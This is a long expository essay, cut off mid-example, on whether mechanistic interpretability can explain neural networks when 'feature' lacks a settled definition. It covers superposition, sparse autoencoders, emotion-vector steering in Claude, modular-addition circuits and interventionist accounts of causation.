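# Can mechanistic interpretability yield understanding when "feature" has no settled definition?

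## Neural networks, features and causal interventions

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of research that tries to explain how an artificial neural network produces its outputs by studying the computation inside it. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers design the training procedure that sets the weights, but they do not choose the methods the trained network uses to solve problems, and mostly do not know what those methods are. Researchers look for parts of the network that represent something, change those parts, and record what happens to the output.

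Interpretability researchers often claim that a particular direction is a network's representation of X, and that changing it changes the output. A direction is, roughly, a fixed pattern across the network's internal numbers. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) made such a claim about Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from their own company, Anthropic. They reported a direction for each of 171 emotion words and tested whether some of them affected the model's stated preferences. The model chose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, and the researchers converted the choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in competitive chess. When they added the "blissful" direction while the model was processing an activity, that activity's score rose by 212 points on average. The "hostile" direction lowered scores by 303.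 Even the smaller effect is large, since a lead of 212 points on the conventional Elo scale means winning about 77 per cent of pairings.

This direction is Claude's representation of bliss only if three things are true. It must stand for bliss itself, not something that accompanies bliss, such as pleasant vocabulary. It must belong to the network, not just to the procedure that produced it. The score must also rise because of what the direction stands for, and a change in the score alone does not show that.

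### Activations, directions and subspaces

A neural network computes in layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers, performs a calculation on it and passes on a new list. The list that a layer produces for a given input is called its activation vector, and each position in the list corresponds to one neuron. Large language models have thousands of numbers per layer for every token (a word or piece of a word), but three are enough to show the arithmetic.

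A sentence might produce the activation (3, 1, 2). The vector d = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length one, defines a direction. Multiplying the matching entries and adding the products gives the activation's projection onto d, which is how far it extends in that direction: 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 2.6. Another sentence, with activation (1, 0, 5), has a projection of only 0.6. If French sentences regularly gave high projections and English ones low projections, a researcher might propose that d represents French text, even though neither of the first two neurons alone would show the pattern as well as the two together.

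A subspace is the set of all points that can be reached by combining several directions. Combining d with (0, 0, 1) gives a plane, in which an activation can vary in two independent ways. Researchers disagree about whether to use a direction or a subspace. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) treats a concept as a multi-dimensional subspace and the single emotion directions as special cases of it.

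The linear representation hypothesis is that networks encode concepts in directions or linear subspaces. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, on which directions are the best description of every concept, from a weak one, on which this is true of only some concepts. They find good support for the weak version and many counterexamples to the strong one, and conclude that the hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings.

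Sofroniew and colleagues relied on the linear assumption. They had the model write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics for every emotion, averaged the activations over each story from the 50th token onwards, and then averaged over all the stories for each emotion. To get the emotion vector, they subtracted the mean across emotions and then removed the main patterns of variation in the model's activations on emotionally neutral text. Subtracting one average from another yields a vector for any word, so the existence of a "blissful" vector is not in itself evidence of anything. The evidence has to come from which texts produce activations with a high projection onto the vector, and from how adding the vector changes the model's behavior.

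### Why single neurons proved poor units

Researchers first hoped to read networks one neuron at a time. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) traces this approach to the "neuron doctrine" of neuroscience, which takes the individual nerve cell as the working unit of the nervous system. An ideal neuron for the concept "blue" would have high values on the word "blue" and stay near zero elsewhere, and raising its value would push the output towards blue things. But most neurons turned out to be polysemantic, meaning that the same neuron takes high values for two or more seemingly unrelated concepts, and changing it affects behaviour connected with each of them. Attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between positions in a text, also turned out to be polysemantic.

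In a transformer, the standard design for language models, every layer adds its results to a running total called the residual stream. This total is a list of numbers, and no operation on it singles out individual positions in the list. An engineer could therefore rotate the axes, adjust the neighbouring weights to match, and leave the computation essentially unchanged, so a concept has no special reason to line up with one position. Individual neurons matter more inside a layer's multi-layer perceptron (the block that transforms each token's activation separately), because a nonlinear function there acts on each number by itself.

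A more specific explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Here, a "feature" is a property that the network encodes with its own direction. Three neurons allow only three mutually perpendicular directions, but they can represent four properties using the directions (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1), each scaled to length one. The projection of any of these onto any other is −1/3. When only the first property is present, at strength 1, the projection onto its own direction is 1 and the other three projections are −1/3, so a simple threshold tells them apart. Every neuron helps encode all four properties and is therefore polysemantic. If all four are present at equal strength, however, the vectors cancel to zero and the information is lost, so superposition is useful only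 when few properties occur together.

Superposition remains a hypothesis about large language models. Barez and colleagues cite Lecomte and colleagues (2024), who showed that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for every property to have its own. Finding polysemantic neurons therefore does not show that superposition caused them.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

If neurons are the wrong units, researchers need another way to find candidate units. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish two approaches. Researchers can start with a concept and look for the matching part of the network, or they can first break the network into parts and then ask what each part does.

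A probe is a concept-first method. It is a small model, usually linear, that researchers train on labelled activations to predict a property, such as whether a text is French. The weights of a linear probe define a direction in activation space. A probe may succeed only because it is flexible enough to fit arbitrary labels, so researchers can train a second probe of the same kind on random labels and check how much better the original does on the real ones.

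A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no list of concepts. It is a small network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and SAE researchers call the dictionary entries "features". Barez and colleagues give the standard objective, which training makes as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - D(z)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1\right], \qquad z = E(h)$$

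Here h is the activation. The encoder E turns it into a code z, a longer list with one entry for each dictionary direction. The decoder D rebuilds the activation by multiplying each direction by its entry and adding up the results. 𝔼 stands for the average over a large sample of text. The first term, the reconstruction error, is the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The second term, the sparsity penalty, is the sum of the sizes of the entries in z, multiplied by a number λ that the researcher chooses. Every nonzero entry increases this penalty.

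The penalty matters because different codes can reconstruct the same activation equally well. Suppose the dictionary consists of the four overlapping directions and the activation is three times the first. The code (3, 0, 0, 0) reconstructs it exactly, but so do (4, 1, 1, 1) and (5, 2, 2, 2), because the four directions sum to zero. The penalties for the three codes are 3λ, 7λ and 11λ, which favours the code with a single active entry. The penalty also shrinks that entry slightly, to 3 − λ/2, so with λ = 0.4 the SAE would output 2.8 instead of 3. Several later designs aim to remove this shrinkage.

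Neither term measures what a direction means or what the network does after that layer. Training favours short, accurate descriptions of activations. Researchers then name each dictionary entry by inspecting the texts on which it is most active, and they have to check separately whether it affects the output. Barez and colleagues warn that many of the entries SAEs extract may have no effect on it.

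### Decoding information and showing its use

A successful probe shows that one can decode a property from an activation. It does not show that later layers use the property, since an activation can carry information left over from earlier processing. The probe may not even have found the property itself.

To test the second worry, Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated four published decoding studies with static word embeddings in place of a language model. These embeddings are fixed vectors that summarise which words tend to occur near which others. Barenholtz averaged the vectors of all the words in a text, ignoring their order. From place names alone, these averages accounted for 50 to 59 per cent of the variance in geographic coordinates, compared with 88 to 91 per cent for earlier probes of the language model Llama-2. The emotion result is more relevant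 to the claim about Claude. Barenholtz applied the method of Sofroniew and colleagues to 709 stories about 12 emotions, taken from an independent replication, whose writer had been instructed never to name the emotion. Using static vectors, Barenholtz could distinguish each emotion from the others with a score of 0.84 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Much of what a decoder detects in such stories could therefore be word association. Barenholtz treats the result as a lower bound on what association can do and does not extend it to causal findings. Sofroniew and colleagues also ran a test that is less open to this objection. They changed only the dose in a message about taking a painkiller, from safe to dangerous, and the projections onto the emotion vectors changed with it.

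To show that a network uses the information in an internal state, researchers intervene by changing that state while the rest of the computation runs as usual. Ablation removes a component's contribution, for example by setting it to zero or to its average. To ablate the direction d from the activation (3, 1, 2), one subtracts 2.6 times d, which leaves (1.44, −1.08, 2), whose projection onto d is zero. If the network then handles French worse, the direction contributed to handling French. An unchanged output is harder to interpret, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere.

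Activation patching replaces an activation from one run with the activation from another. A researcher can swap in the whole vector (1, 0, 5) or only its part along d. Swapping only that part lowers the projection from 2.6 to 0.6 and gives (1.8, −0.6, 2). Researchers usually measure the effect of the replaced part by the change in a score, such as the difference between the network's outputs for the right next word and a wrong one. Interchange interventions also compare the result of each swap with the prediction of a simpler algorithm.

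Steering adds a multiple of a direction to an activation. If the direction d is (0.6, 0.8, 0), adding 2d to the activation (3, 1, 2) gives (4.2, 2.6, 2) and raises its projection onto d from 2.6 to 4.6. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) points out that steering and patching are similar operations, but engineers steer a model to adapt it, while researchers patch it to analyse it. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) found that steering works better for concepts whose positive and negative examples have activations that lie further apart. In a synthetic network where they knew the true direction, greater separation also went with a more accurate estimate of that direction. A failure to steer may therefore mean only that the researcher has estimated the direction poorly.

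The emotion study combined decoding with steering. It steered with 35 of its vectors, each at half the typical length of the activations in the affected layers, which is a strong push. The better a vector's projection had predicted the model's preferences, the more steering with that vector shifted them (a correlation of 0.85). This is better evidence than the figure of 212 points alone, because a general disturbance to the model would not produce a graded pattern with the right signs. But the pattern is also compatible with a less interesting explanation, that the vectors share a component for "pleasant" or "unpleasant" which causes most of the effect.

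### Three questions and five views

A direction that changes the output is at most one part of an explanation. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) define a mechanism, following the philosophers Bechtel and Abrahamsen, as a structure that performs a function because of its parts, their operations and their organisation. A circuit is a part of the network's computation that a researcher claims produces a particular behaviour. The best-known example continues repeated sequences. Given the tokens A B C A B, a small transformer predicts C using two attention heads. One copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C carries information about B. The other, operating at the second B, uses that information to locate C. Researchers can state what each part of this circuit does and how the parts fit together, whereas for the "blissful" vector they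 can state only that adding it changes the output.

Such work tends to mix three questions. One is what counts as a "feature". Some definitions require only that a direction correspond to something people can interpret, while others also require that changing it affect behaviour. The "blissful" vector might therefore count as a feature before the steering experiment under the first kind of definition, but only after it under the second.

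No definition of "feature" can settle whether features are real divisions in the network. Sharkey and colleagues ask how to carve a network "at its joints". The researchers drew up the list of 171 emotion words, and a list of 20 or 500 words would have produced 20 or 500 vectors. Philosophers would ask whether such vectors form a natural kind, a group that reflects real divisions in the world, so that what one learns from some members holds for others.

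People can accept every measurement in an experiment that steers a feature and still disagree about what the experiment shows. For example, *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) accepts that the emotion representations influence Claude's output but disputes the label "functional emotions", because emotions in living things also reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation.

Researchers and philosophers have answered these questions in five broad ways. Some hold that interventions are enough. If a network responds to changes as a simpler algorithm predicts, they accept the claim about its mechanism, whatever one calls a feature. Others believe that networks contain real units that exist before anyone looks for them, and that experiments lead to understanding when they find those units. A third group holds that a causal claim has no definite content until the researcher has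 stated which quantity the experiment should measure and under what assumptions the data can determine it. Pluralists see no need for a single definition and judge each notion of a feature by how useful it is in a particular inquiry. The sharpest critics think the search for mechanisms is misguided, since large networks may not divide into parts that people could understand.

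## What researchers mean by a feature

Researchers use "feature" for variables in a network's computation, for properties of its inputs, and for geometric objects that need not mean anything. Even the number of features in a layer can depend on which definition they use.

### Variables, properties and assumptions

When interpretability researchers define features explicitly, they often describe them as the basic elements of the algorithm that a network runs. A 2022 essay in Anthropic's article series, the Transformer Circuits Thread, compares activations to the variables of a computer program. An engineer without the program's source code has to work out which parts of its memory hold which variables. What a variable means ultimately depends on how the program uses it. On this definition, a layer has as many features as the algorithm has variables at that point. The definition assumes that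 the network runs a single algorithm that someone could write down, and the clearest examples of such algorithms come from small networks trained on artificial tasks such as arithmetic.

A feature in this sense need not be interpretable to people. The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* points out that a network could compute entirely with directions in superposition even if many of them matched no concept people would recognise.

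In everyday research, "feature" more often means a property of the input that the network represents, and researchers expect changing that representation to have sensible results. French text is a feature in this sense if strengthening its representation makes the output more French. This definition is easier to apply, but researchers have to judge which results are sensible, and they can only test properties they have thought of.

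Theoretical work often takes features as given. The argument that three neurons can hold four properties starts from a list of those properties. It shows how a network could store them in superposition, but not how to draw up such a list for a real network.

### Neurons, dictionary entries, nodes and subspaces

Other definitions identify a feature with something inside the network, most simply a neuron. Since most neurons are polysemantic, Chris Olah's team at Anthropic treated a feature as whatever a large enough network would dedicate a neuron to. The forum post *In the context of AI interp. What is a feature exactly?* objects that this begs the question, because one still has to know what such a network would dedicate its neurons to. The larger network is also hypothetical, so experiments on the existing one cannot test the definition directly.

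For researchers who use sparse autoencoders, a feature is an entry in the learned dictionary. *Methodological disaster zone* more cautiously calls each entry's direction a "candidate feature direction". The researcher sets the maximum number of features by choosing the dictionary's size, and a second training run may produce different features. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq argues that the features a network computes with need not form a dictionary for its activations at all. If he is right, a sparse autoencoder could reconstruct every activation perfectly and still identify the wrong features.

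In circuit research, the units are the circuit's nodes. According to Barez and colleagues, a node can be a whole component, such as an attention head, or a smaller unit, such as an SAE feature. Some circuit studies look for the smallest set of components that reproduces an ability across a dataset. Others trace how features lead to the output for a single prompt. The same network can therefore have a few dozen nodes in one study and thousands in another.

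In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) give the most permissive definition, that a feature "is simply a subspace". They treat whether it is interpretable or meaningful as a separate question that needs its own evidence. Any space with more than one dimension contains infinitely many subspaces, so by this definition every layer with more than one neuron has infinitely many features. Finding a feature is therefore trivial, and all the scientific work is in showing something further about it.

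Barez and colleagues define a feature associated with a concept as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation predicts the concept and is causally relevant to it. They leave open whether the structure is a direction, a plane or something curved. They also warn that a direction that controls whether a model refuses requests may not be the only representation of refusal, or a complete one. Several structures could therefore qualify as the feature for one concept.

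### What counts as a concept

A definition that links features to concepts must also explain what a concept is. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information identifiable in different contexts. "Financial institution" is a concept, but the word "bank" alone does not identify it, since a bank may also be the side of a river. They explicitly allow concepts that people have no words for, but they also say they use "feature" for any representation of a *human-interpretable* concept. That wording excludes features for concepts that humans cannot interpret, while their formal definition allows them.

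Researchers in causal representation learning, a branch of machine learning that tries to recover the hidden causes of data, usually assume that real underlying variables generated the data and treat these variables as the concepts to recover. Joshi and colleagues point out that interpretability researchers have no true list of such variables to check against. They propose asking instead what a representation allows an investigator to find out with the available tools. Their example is a pair of iron filings, one magnetised. Looking at the filings or weighing them reveals no difference, but a magnet does. Similarly, if sentiment and topic always change together in the available texts, no one can test whether a network represents sentiment separately from topic.

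### Bleggs and rubes

A toy example shows how far the counts can diverge. Suppose a network has to name the object in a picture, and the object is always a blue egg ("blegg"), a blue cube ("blube"), a red egg ("regg") or a red cube ("rube"). The first number in one layer encodes colour, with 1 for blue and −1 for red, and the second encodes shape, with 1 for an egg and −1 for a cube. The first two numbers are then (1, 1) for a blegg, (1, −1) for a blube, (−1, 1) for a regg and (−1, −1) for a rube. The researcher has twenty pictures, which also differ in small ways, such as how furry or translucent the object is. Further numbers in the layer encode these differences.

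If features are the variables of the algorithm, the layer seems to have two main features, colour and shape. An engineer might even have set the weights by hand to make this true.

But one can also assign a direction to each kind of object and count four features. The next layer could score the answer "blegg" by adding the first two numbers. This sum is proportional to the projection onto the blegg direction, (0.71, 0.71), so the same arithmetic fits both descriptions. An SAE's sparsity penalty would favour the four object directions. Writing (1, 1) in terms of colour and shape takes two entries of 1, with a penalty of 2λ, while writing it with the blegg direction takes one entry of 1.41, with a penalty of 1.41λ. Both reconstruct the activation equally well, apart from the slight shrinkage that the penalty causes.

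With a larger dictionary, the SAE could give each of the twenty pictures its own entry. It would then capture every difference in fur and translucence with only one entry active at a time, so the layer would have twenty features. Such a dictionary memorises the pictures, but it accurately describes what the layer does on them.

Interventions do not necessarily settle which description is right. Changing the first number of a blegg from 1 to −1 makes the network answer "regg". Pushing the activation along the rube direction until it reaches (−1, −1) makes it answer "rube". Both results are sensible, so both sets of features qualify under a definition based on manipulation. The descriptions differ more in what they predict about new cases. For a blue sphere, a researcher who believes in a colour feature would expect a positive first number, while the list of four objects gives no basis for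 a prediction. The list is still useful for checking how the network handles each kind of object, and pluralists use such cases to argue that what counts as a feature should depend on the purpose of the study.

### The modular-addition network

The variables of the algorithm may be unclear even in a very small network. The standard test case is modular addition, in which a network receives two whole numbers, a and b, and has to give the remainder after dividing a + b by a fixed number P. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 9 + 5 gives 2.

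Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a one-layer transformer that had learned this task for P = 113. The network placed each number on circles and added by rotation. For a frequency w, it represented a by the pair cos(wa) and sin(wa), and did the same for b. It then computed the position of the sum, which a standard identity gives:

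$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

The score for each possible answer c was a weighted sum of terms cos(w(a + b − c)) at five frequencies w. Every term reaches its maximum when c is correct, and the terms largely cancel at other values of c.

The evidence for these features is unusually good. Nanda and colleagues identified ten directions in the activations of the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a sine and a cosine direction for each of five frequencies. The predicted functions explained 93 to 98 per cent of the variance along these directions. Ablating the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while ablating the others slightly improved it.

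But the identity requires multiplication, and an MLP of this kind only takes weighted sums and sets negative values to zero. According to the first account, the MLP multiplied the sines and cosines. The researchers had checked its outputs on all 12,769 possible pairs of inputs but had not explained how it could multiply.

A later hypothesis filled the gap with the identity xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4. For x = 3 and y = 2, this gives 6.25 − 0.25 = 6. An MLP can approximate the squaring function with connected line segments, so it could multiply by approximating two squares and subtracting one from the other.

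The account changed again when Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found that the MLP was estimating the area under a curve. The exact area is

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\varphi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\varphi)\,d\varphi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(k(a+b-c))$$

where ReLU sets negative values to zero and k is the frequency, with the factor 2π/P included. Each neuron has its own value of φ and supplies one thin rectangle under the curve. Adding the rectangles gives approximately the score on the right. In the main network the approximation was off by only 3 to 5 per cent. The researchers trained 151 networks from different random starting points, and in 100 of them every neuron they considered had matching input and output frequencies. In 78 of these, the output angle was also close to twice the input angle, as the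 integral requires, at all the main frequencies.

Yip and colleagues studied a different kind of network, with P = 59 and attention fixed to give both numbers equal weight. Zhong and colleagues (2023) had found that such networks could learn a different method, which they called the "pizza" algorithm to distinguish it from the original "clock". *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) explains that a clock circuit adds the two angles, which requires multiplication, while a pizza circuit adds the two vectors directly. The integral therefore does not prove that the original network worked in the same way.

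A network's outputs also don't reliably show which algorithm it runs. In the networks that Yip and colleagues studied, the pizza formula explained 86 per cent of the variance in the scores, and the clock formula 98 per cent. They traced the difference to weaker signals at twice each main frequency, which compensate where the pizza method works badly. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) then described both methods as versions of one more abstract algorithm. Each group of neurons with the same frequency raises the scores of a roughly evenly spaced set of answers, and combining the groups singles out the right one.

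The circles remained in every revised account. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven studies in which networks trained on this task developed the same two-dimensional structure. The revisions changed the explanation of the step from the circles for a and b to the circle for their sum. A researcher seeking the basic elements of that step would have looked first for products, then for squares, and finally for rectangles. Correctly predicting a layer's inputs and outputs was not enough to identify the units inside it, even in a network small enough to test on every possible input.

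### Vehicle and content

Some of the confusion about features is only verbal. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) recommend a distinction from the philosophy of mind between the vehicle and the content of a representation. The vehicle is the internal state that represents something, such as a direction in activation space, and the content is what it represents, such as a curve in a picture.

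Researchers often use "feature" both for a property of the input and for the part of the network that detects it. The blog post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples from two influential papers. Olah and colleagues (2020) write that weights connect features, which implies that features are inside the network, but they also describe a dog's head as a feature that neurons recognise. Elhage and colleagues (2022) mostly use the word for visible properties, such as the colour red or a dog's snout, but they also apply it to curve detectors, which are parts of the network.

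The distinction between content and vehicle resolves some disputes about counting. If a network represents the twelve months as points on one circle, it has twelve contents but only one vehicle, provided the whole circle counts as the vehicle. The distinction also separates a question about content, whether a language model represents facts about its users or only patterns in their words, from a question about vehicles, whether it does so with single neurons or with directions. Williams and colleagues add that contents can be of different kinds. A network might represent Paris or the fact that Paris is the capital of France, and the word "feature" does not mark this difference.

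Distinguishing vehicles from contents doesn't resolve the example of bleggs and rubes. The colour axis represents colour and the blegg direction represents bleggs, so the two descriptions differ in both vehicles and contents, and researchers still have to choose between them. Williams and colleagues doubt that every network has a single correct decomposition. They mention feature splitting, in which an SAE yields more and finer features or fewer and coarser ones depending on the researcher's settings, with no principled basis for choosing between them.

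What gives a vehicle its content is also an open question. A direction active for pictures of cats might represent cats, or only cat-shaped things. The answer could depend on the inputs that activate the direction, the outputs it influences, the training examples, or its relations to other vehicles. These criteria can conflict, and some experiments cannot separate them. Williams and colleagues cite Harding (2023), who argued that one method of removing a property from activations cannot distinguish the content a researcher has in mind from other content that accompanies it.

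In a comment on the blog post, a reader points out that "feature" would still be ambiguous even if everyone used it only for vehicles. Some researchers find features through local statistics, as when they use an SAE to find a compact description of one layer. Others find them through their effect on the whole computation. The two approaches may not produce the same list of features.

### Choosing a unit to intervene on

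Anyone running an experiment has to choose a unit, whatever they call it. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, compare the options using the idea of a mediator, an internal part through which the input affects the output. The usual measure of its importance is the indirect effect:

$$\mathrm{IE} = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid do(z = z_2))$$

Here m is a score for the network's output on input x, and z is the mediator. The formula compares the score when z has its normal value, z₁, with the score after the researcher sets z to another value, z₂. Because z can be any part of the network, from one neuron to a whole layer, the researcher must choose the unit on other grounds.

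Whole layers are few and easy to test, but each carries so much information that finding it has an effect explains little about how the network works. Neurons are more precise, and researchers can test them one by one, but most are polysemantic. Groups of neurons could capture properties that single ones miss, but the 512 neurons in the MLP that Nanda and colleagues studied form more than 10¹⁵⁴ possible groups, too many to test. Attention heads are far fewer, but each usually has several roles, and other heads may compensate when a researcher removes one.

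Directions and subspaces that do not line up with neurons often match concepts better than individual neurons do. There are infinitely many of them, so researchers have to find them with a probe, an SAE or another trained tool. The numbers that define such a direction are then not part of the original network, and the choice of tool can affect the result. Mueller and colleagues also note that an SAE direction is not always a subspace in the strict sense, because computing its activation often involves a non-linear step. An SAE feature may therefore not meet even Joshi and colleagues' very permissive definition, at least when it is applied to the original activations.

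### Features that are not single directions

Most causal studies use linear units, but some representations do not fit a single direction. Mueller and colleagues cite Engels and colleagues (2024), who found that language models represent days of the week and months of the year in circles. Suppose the months lie in order around a circle of radius 1, 30 degrees apart, starting with January at 30 degrees. Moving from January to April means adding the vector (−1.37, 0.37). Adding the same vector to July gives (−2.23, −0.13), which is far outside the circle, while October is at (0.5, −0.87). Moving three months later requires a rotation, which no single steering vector can produce for every month.

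Mueller and colleagues also report that non-linear probes extract many concepts more easily than linear ones, and that non-linear methods of erasing a concept tend to work better than linear ones. The probe results are weaker evidence, since a flexible probe may do some of the computation itself. The erasure results are harder to dismiss, because if the network stores a concept only in certain directions, removing those directions should be enough to erase it.

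Whether a circle counts against the linear representation hypothesis depends on how "feature" is defined. A circle lies in a plane, which is a linear subspace, so the plane is a feature under Joshi and colleagues' definition. If every feature must be a single direction, the circle is either two features, a sine and a cosine, or a counterexample. Nanda and colleagues describe the sines and cosines in their network as linear directions, while Barez and colleagues cite the same study among the counterexamples to the hypothesis.

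### Where the definitions agree and conflict

In all these definitions, a feature is a part that a researcher can pick out of a larger whole and refer to again. The definitions differ on whether a feature has to match a concept, whether it has to affect behaviour, and what determines how many features there are.

| A feature is | Must it match a concept? | Must it affect behaviour? | What determines the number? |
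|---|---|---|---|
| A variable of the network's algorithm | No | Yes | The algorithm, if there is only one |
| A property whose representation people can manipulate | Yes | Yes | The properties that researchers test |
| Something assumed in a theory | No | No | The theorist |
| A neuron | No | No | The network's design |
| A direction, under the linear representation hypothesis | Yes | Yes | The concepts that the network encodes linearly |
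| An SAE dictionary entry | No | No | Mainly the chosen dictionary size |
| A circuit node | No | Yes | The behaviour and level of detail under study |
| Any subspace (Joshi and colleagues) | No | No | Nothing, as there are infinitely many |
| A predictive and causally relevant structure (Barez and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | The concepts, though one may have several structures |

The "blissful" vector from the emotion study is a feature under some definitions but not others. For Joshi and colleagues, the line through it is a feature, but so is a line in a random direction. The vector is not a neuron, and it is an SAE feature only if a dictionary happens to contain it. It counts as a variable of Claude's algorithm only if some later operation uses it, and steering alone does not identify that operation. Under Barez and colleagues' definition, whether it is a feature depends on whether a stronger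 preference for an activity counts as an expression of bliss.

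## The view that interventions are enough

Some researchers would test the "blissful" vector without first deciding whether it is a feature. They treat any neuron, direction or subspace as a candidate, predict what will happen when they change it, and accept it as part of the explanation if the prediction holds. They can then leave "feature" undefined and use experiments to decide which units matter. The idea comes from philosophical work on causation and on scientific experiments. The theory of causal abstraction turns it into a mathematical test for neural networks.

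### Causes as handles

The philosopher James Woodward defends an interventionist account of causation, on which X causes Y if changing X in the right way would change Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains why "in the right way" matters. A barometer's reading falls before a storm because low air pressure causes both. Moving the needle by hand does not bring on a storm, so the reading does not cause storms. But if people look up the air pressure first and set the needle to match, the reading will still correlate with storms even though it doesn't cause them. Drug trials can also mislead, because patients may recover through the placebo effect of receiving treatment even though the drug itself does nothing.

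Woodward therefore sets four conditions for an intervention on X that is meant to test X's effect on Y. The intervention must fully determine X, overriding its usual causes. It must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X. Nothing that causes the intervention may affect Y by such a route either. The intervention must also leave Y's other causes unchanged, except any on the path from X to Y.

These conditions are themselves causal, so they cannot reduce causation to something simpler. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the account is still informative, because one can check the conditions without already knowing whether X causes Y. Woodward (2015) presents the account as a contribution to methodology, not a theory of what causation ultimately is. Interpretability researchers can likewise use it as a method without deciding whether directions are real divisions in a network.

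A simplified version of an example from the encyclopedia shows what interventions add to a successful probe. Let X be a network's input, Y a quantity that a probe can decode from one layer, and Z the output. Two networks both compute Y = 2X, but the first computes Z = X + 3Y and the second computes Z = 7X. They give the same Y and Z for every input. For example, an input of 1 gives Y = 2 and Z = 7 in both. But if a researcher sets Y to 0 while the input stays at 1, the first network's output drops to 1 and the second's stays at 7, which shows that only the first network uses Y.

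Interventionists also don't require a cause to be a physical object or process. They count a gardener's failure to water a plant as a cause of its death, because watering it would have prevented it. Some rival theories reject this, since nothing passes from the gardener to the plant. For an interventionist, a direction spread over thousands of neurons can be a cause, and so can a neuron that stays at zero.

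### Hacking's argument from use

The philosopher Ian Hacking used manipulation to argue that unobservable things exist. According to the London Review of Books' review of his 1983 book *Representing and Intervening*, a friend told him about an experiment on a tiny ball of niobium. The experimenter was looking for free quarks by checking whether the ball's charge passed from positive to negative at zero or at one third of an electron's charge. To change the charge, the experimenter sprayed the ball with electrons or positrons. Hacking concluded that "if you can spray them then they are real".

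The electrons in this story are a tool for studying something else. Philosophers call Hacking's position entity realism. Sankey (2012), in *Reference, Success and Entity Realism*, describes it as realism about entities that does not depend on the truth of theories. Similarly, researchers might use a direction reliably without a settled theory of features. Sofroniew and colleagues used emotion vectors in this way to study a model's preferences.

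The analogy is imperfect because the dispute is about whether a particular direction is a unit, not whether the numbers in an activation exist, which nobody doubts. A researcher can "spray" any direction, including a random one, so Hacking's argument helps only with directions whose effects are specific and reliable enough to be useful in further experiments. Philosophers also disagree about what the argument is. Miller (2016) offers five readings in *What is Hacking's argument for entity realism?* On one, the success of such experiments would be a miracle if the entities did not exist, and on another, Hacking gives no argument at all.

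### Treating an algorithm as a causal model

Even a specific and reliable effect does not explain how a network gets from its input to its output. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares the network with a whole algorithm and describes both as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that determines its value from the others. In the network, the variables are the neurons and the rules come from the weights. In the algorithm, the variables and rules represent the steps that a researcher thinks the network carries out. The simplest intervention replaces one variable's rule with a fixed value and leaves the other rules unchanged.

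Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. A researcher might propose an algorithm with one intermediate variable, S = a + b, and the output O = S + c. For the input (1, 2, 3), S is 3 and O is 6. For (4, 5, 6), S is 9 and O is 15. If the researcher runs the algorithm on (1, 2, 3) but sets S to 9, the output is 9 + 3 = 12. If the network works this way, making the same change inside it should also give 12.

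Describing the algorithm can add to an explanation even if the neurons already provide a complete causal account, because a less detailed account can be better. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. A bird trained to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson target. Saying that the crimson caused the peck would be misleading, because the bird would also have pecked at scarlet. Likewise, if many different activations lead to the same output because they all encode S = 9, then naming S identifies what the output depends on.

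### Intervening and translating in either order

To compare the two models, the researcher needs an alignment. It assigns a part of the network to each variable of the algorithm, together with a function that translates the state of that part into a value of the variable. The parts may not overlap, and the researcher can ignore whatever is left over. Together, these functions make up the alignment map, τ. A second map, ω, translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

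$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Solve}(L_i)\big) = \mathrm{Solve}\big(H_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm, and "Solve" gives the values of all the variables once the model has run. On the left, the researcher intervenes on the network and then translates the result. On the right, the researcher translates the intervention and then carries it out on the algorithm. Both sides must give the same values.

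A network with two hidden neurons is small enough to check by hand. Suppose its weights give

$$h_1 = 0.6(a+b) + 0.8c, \qquad h_2 = 0.8(a+b) - 0.6c, \qquad \text{output} = 1.4h_1 + 0.2h_2$$

Both neurons mix S with c, so neither represents S alone. But the projection of the activation onto the direction d = (0.6, 0.8) always equals S. The input (1, 2, 3) produces the activation (4.2, 0.6), whose projection onto d is 3, and an output of 6. The input (4, 5, 6) produces the activation (10.2, 3.6), whose projection is 9, and an output of 15.

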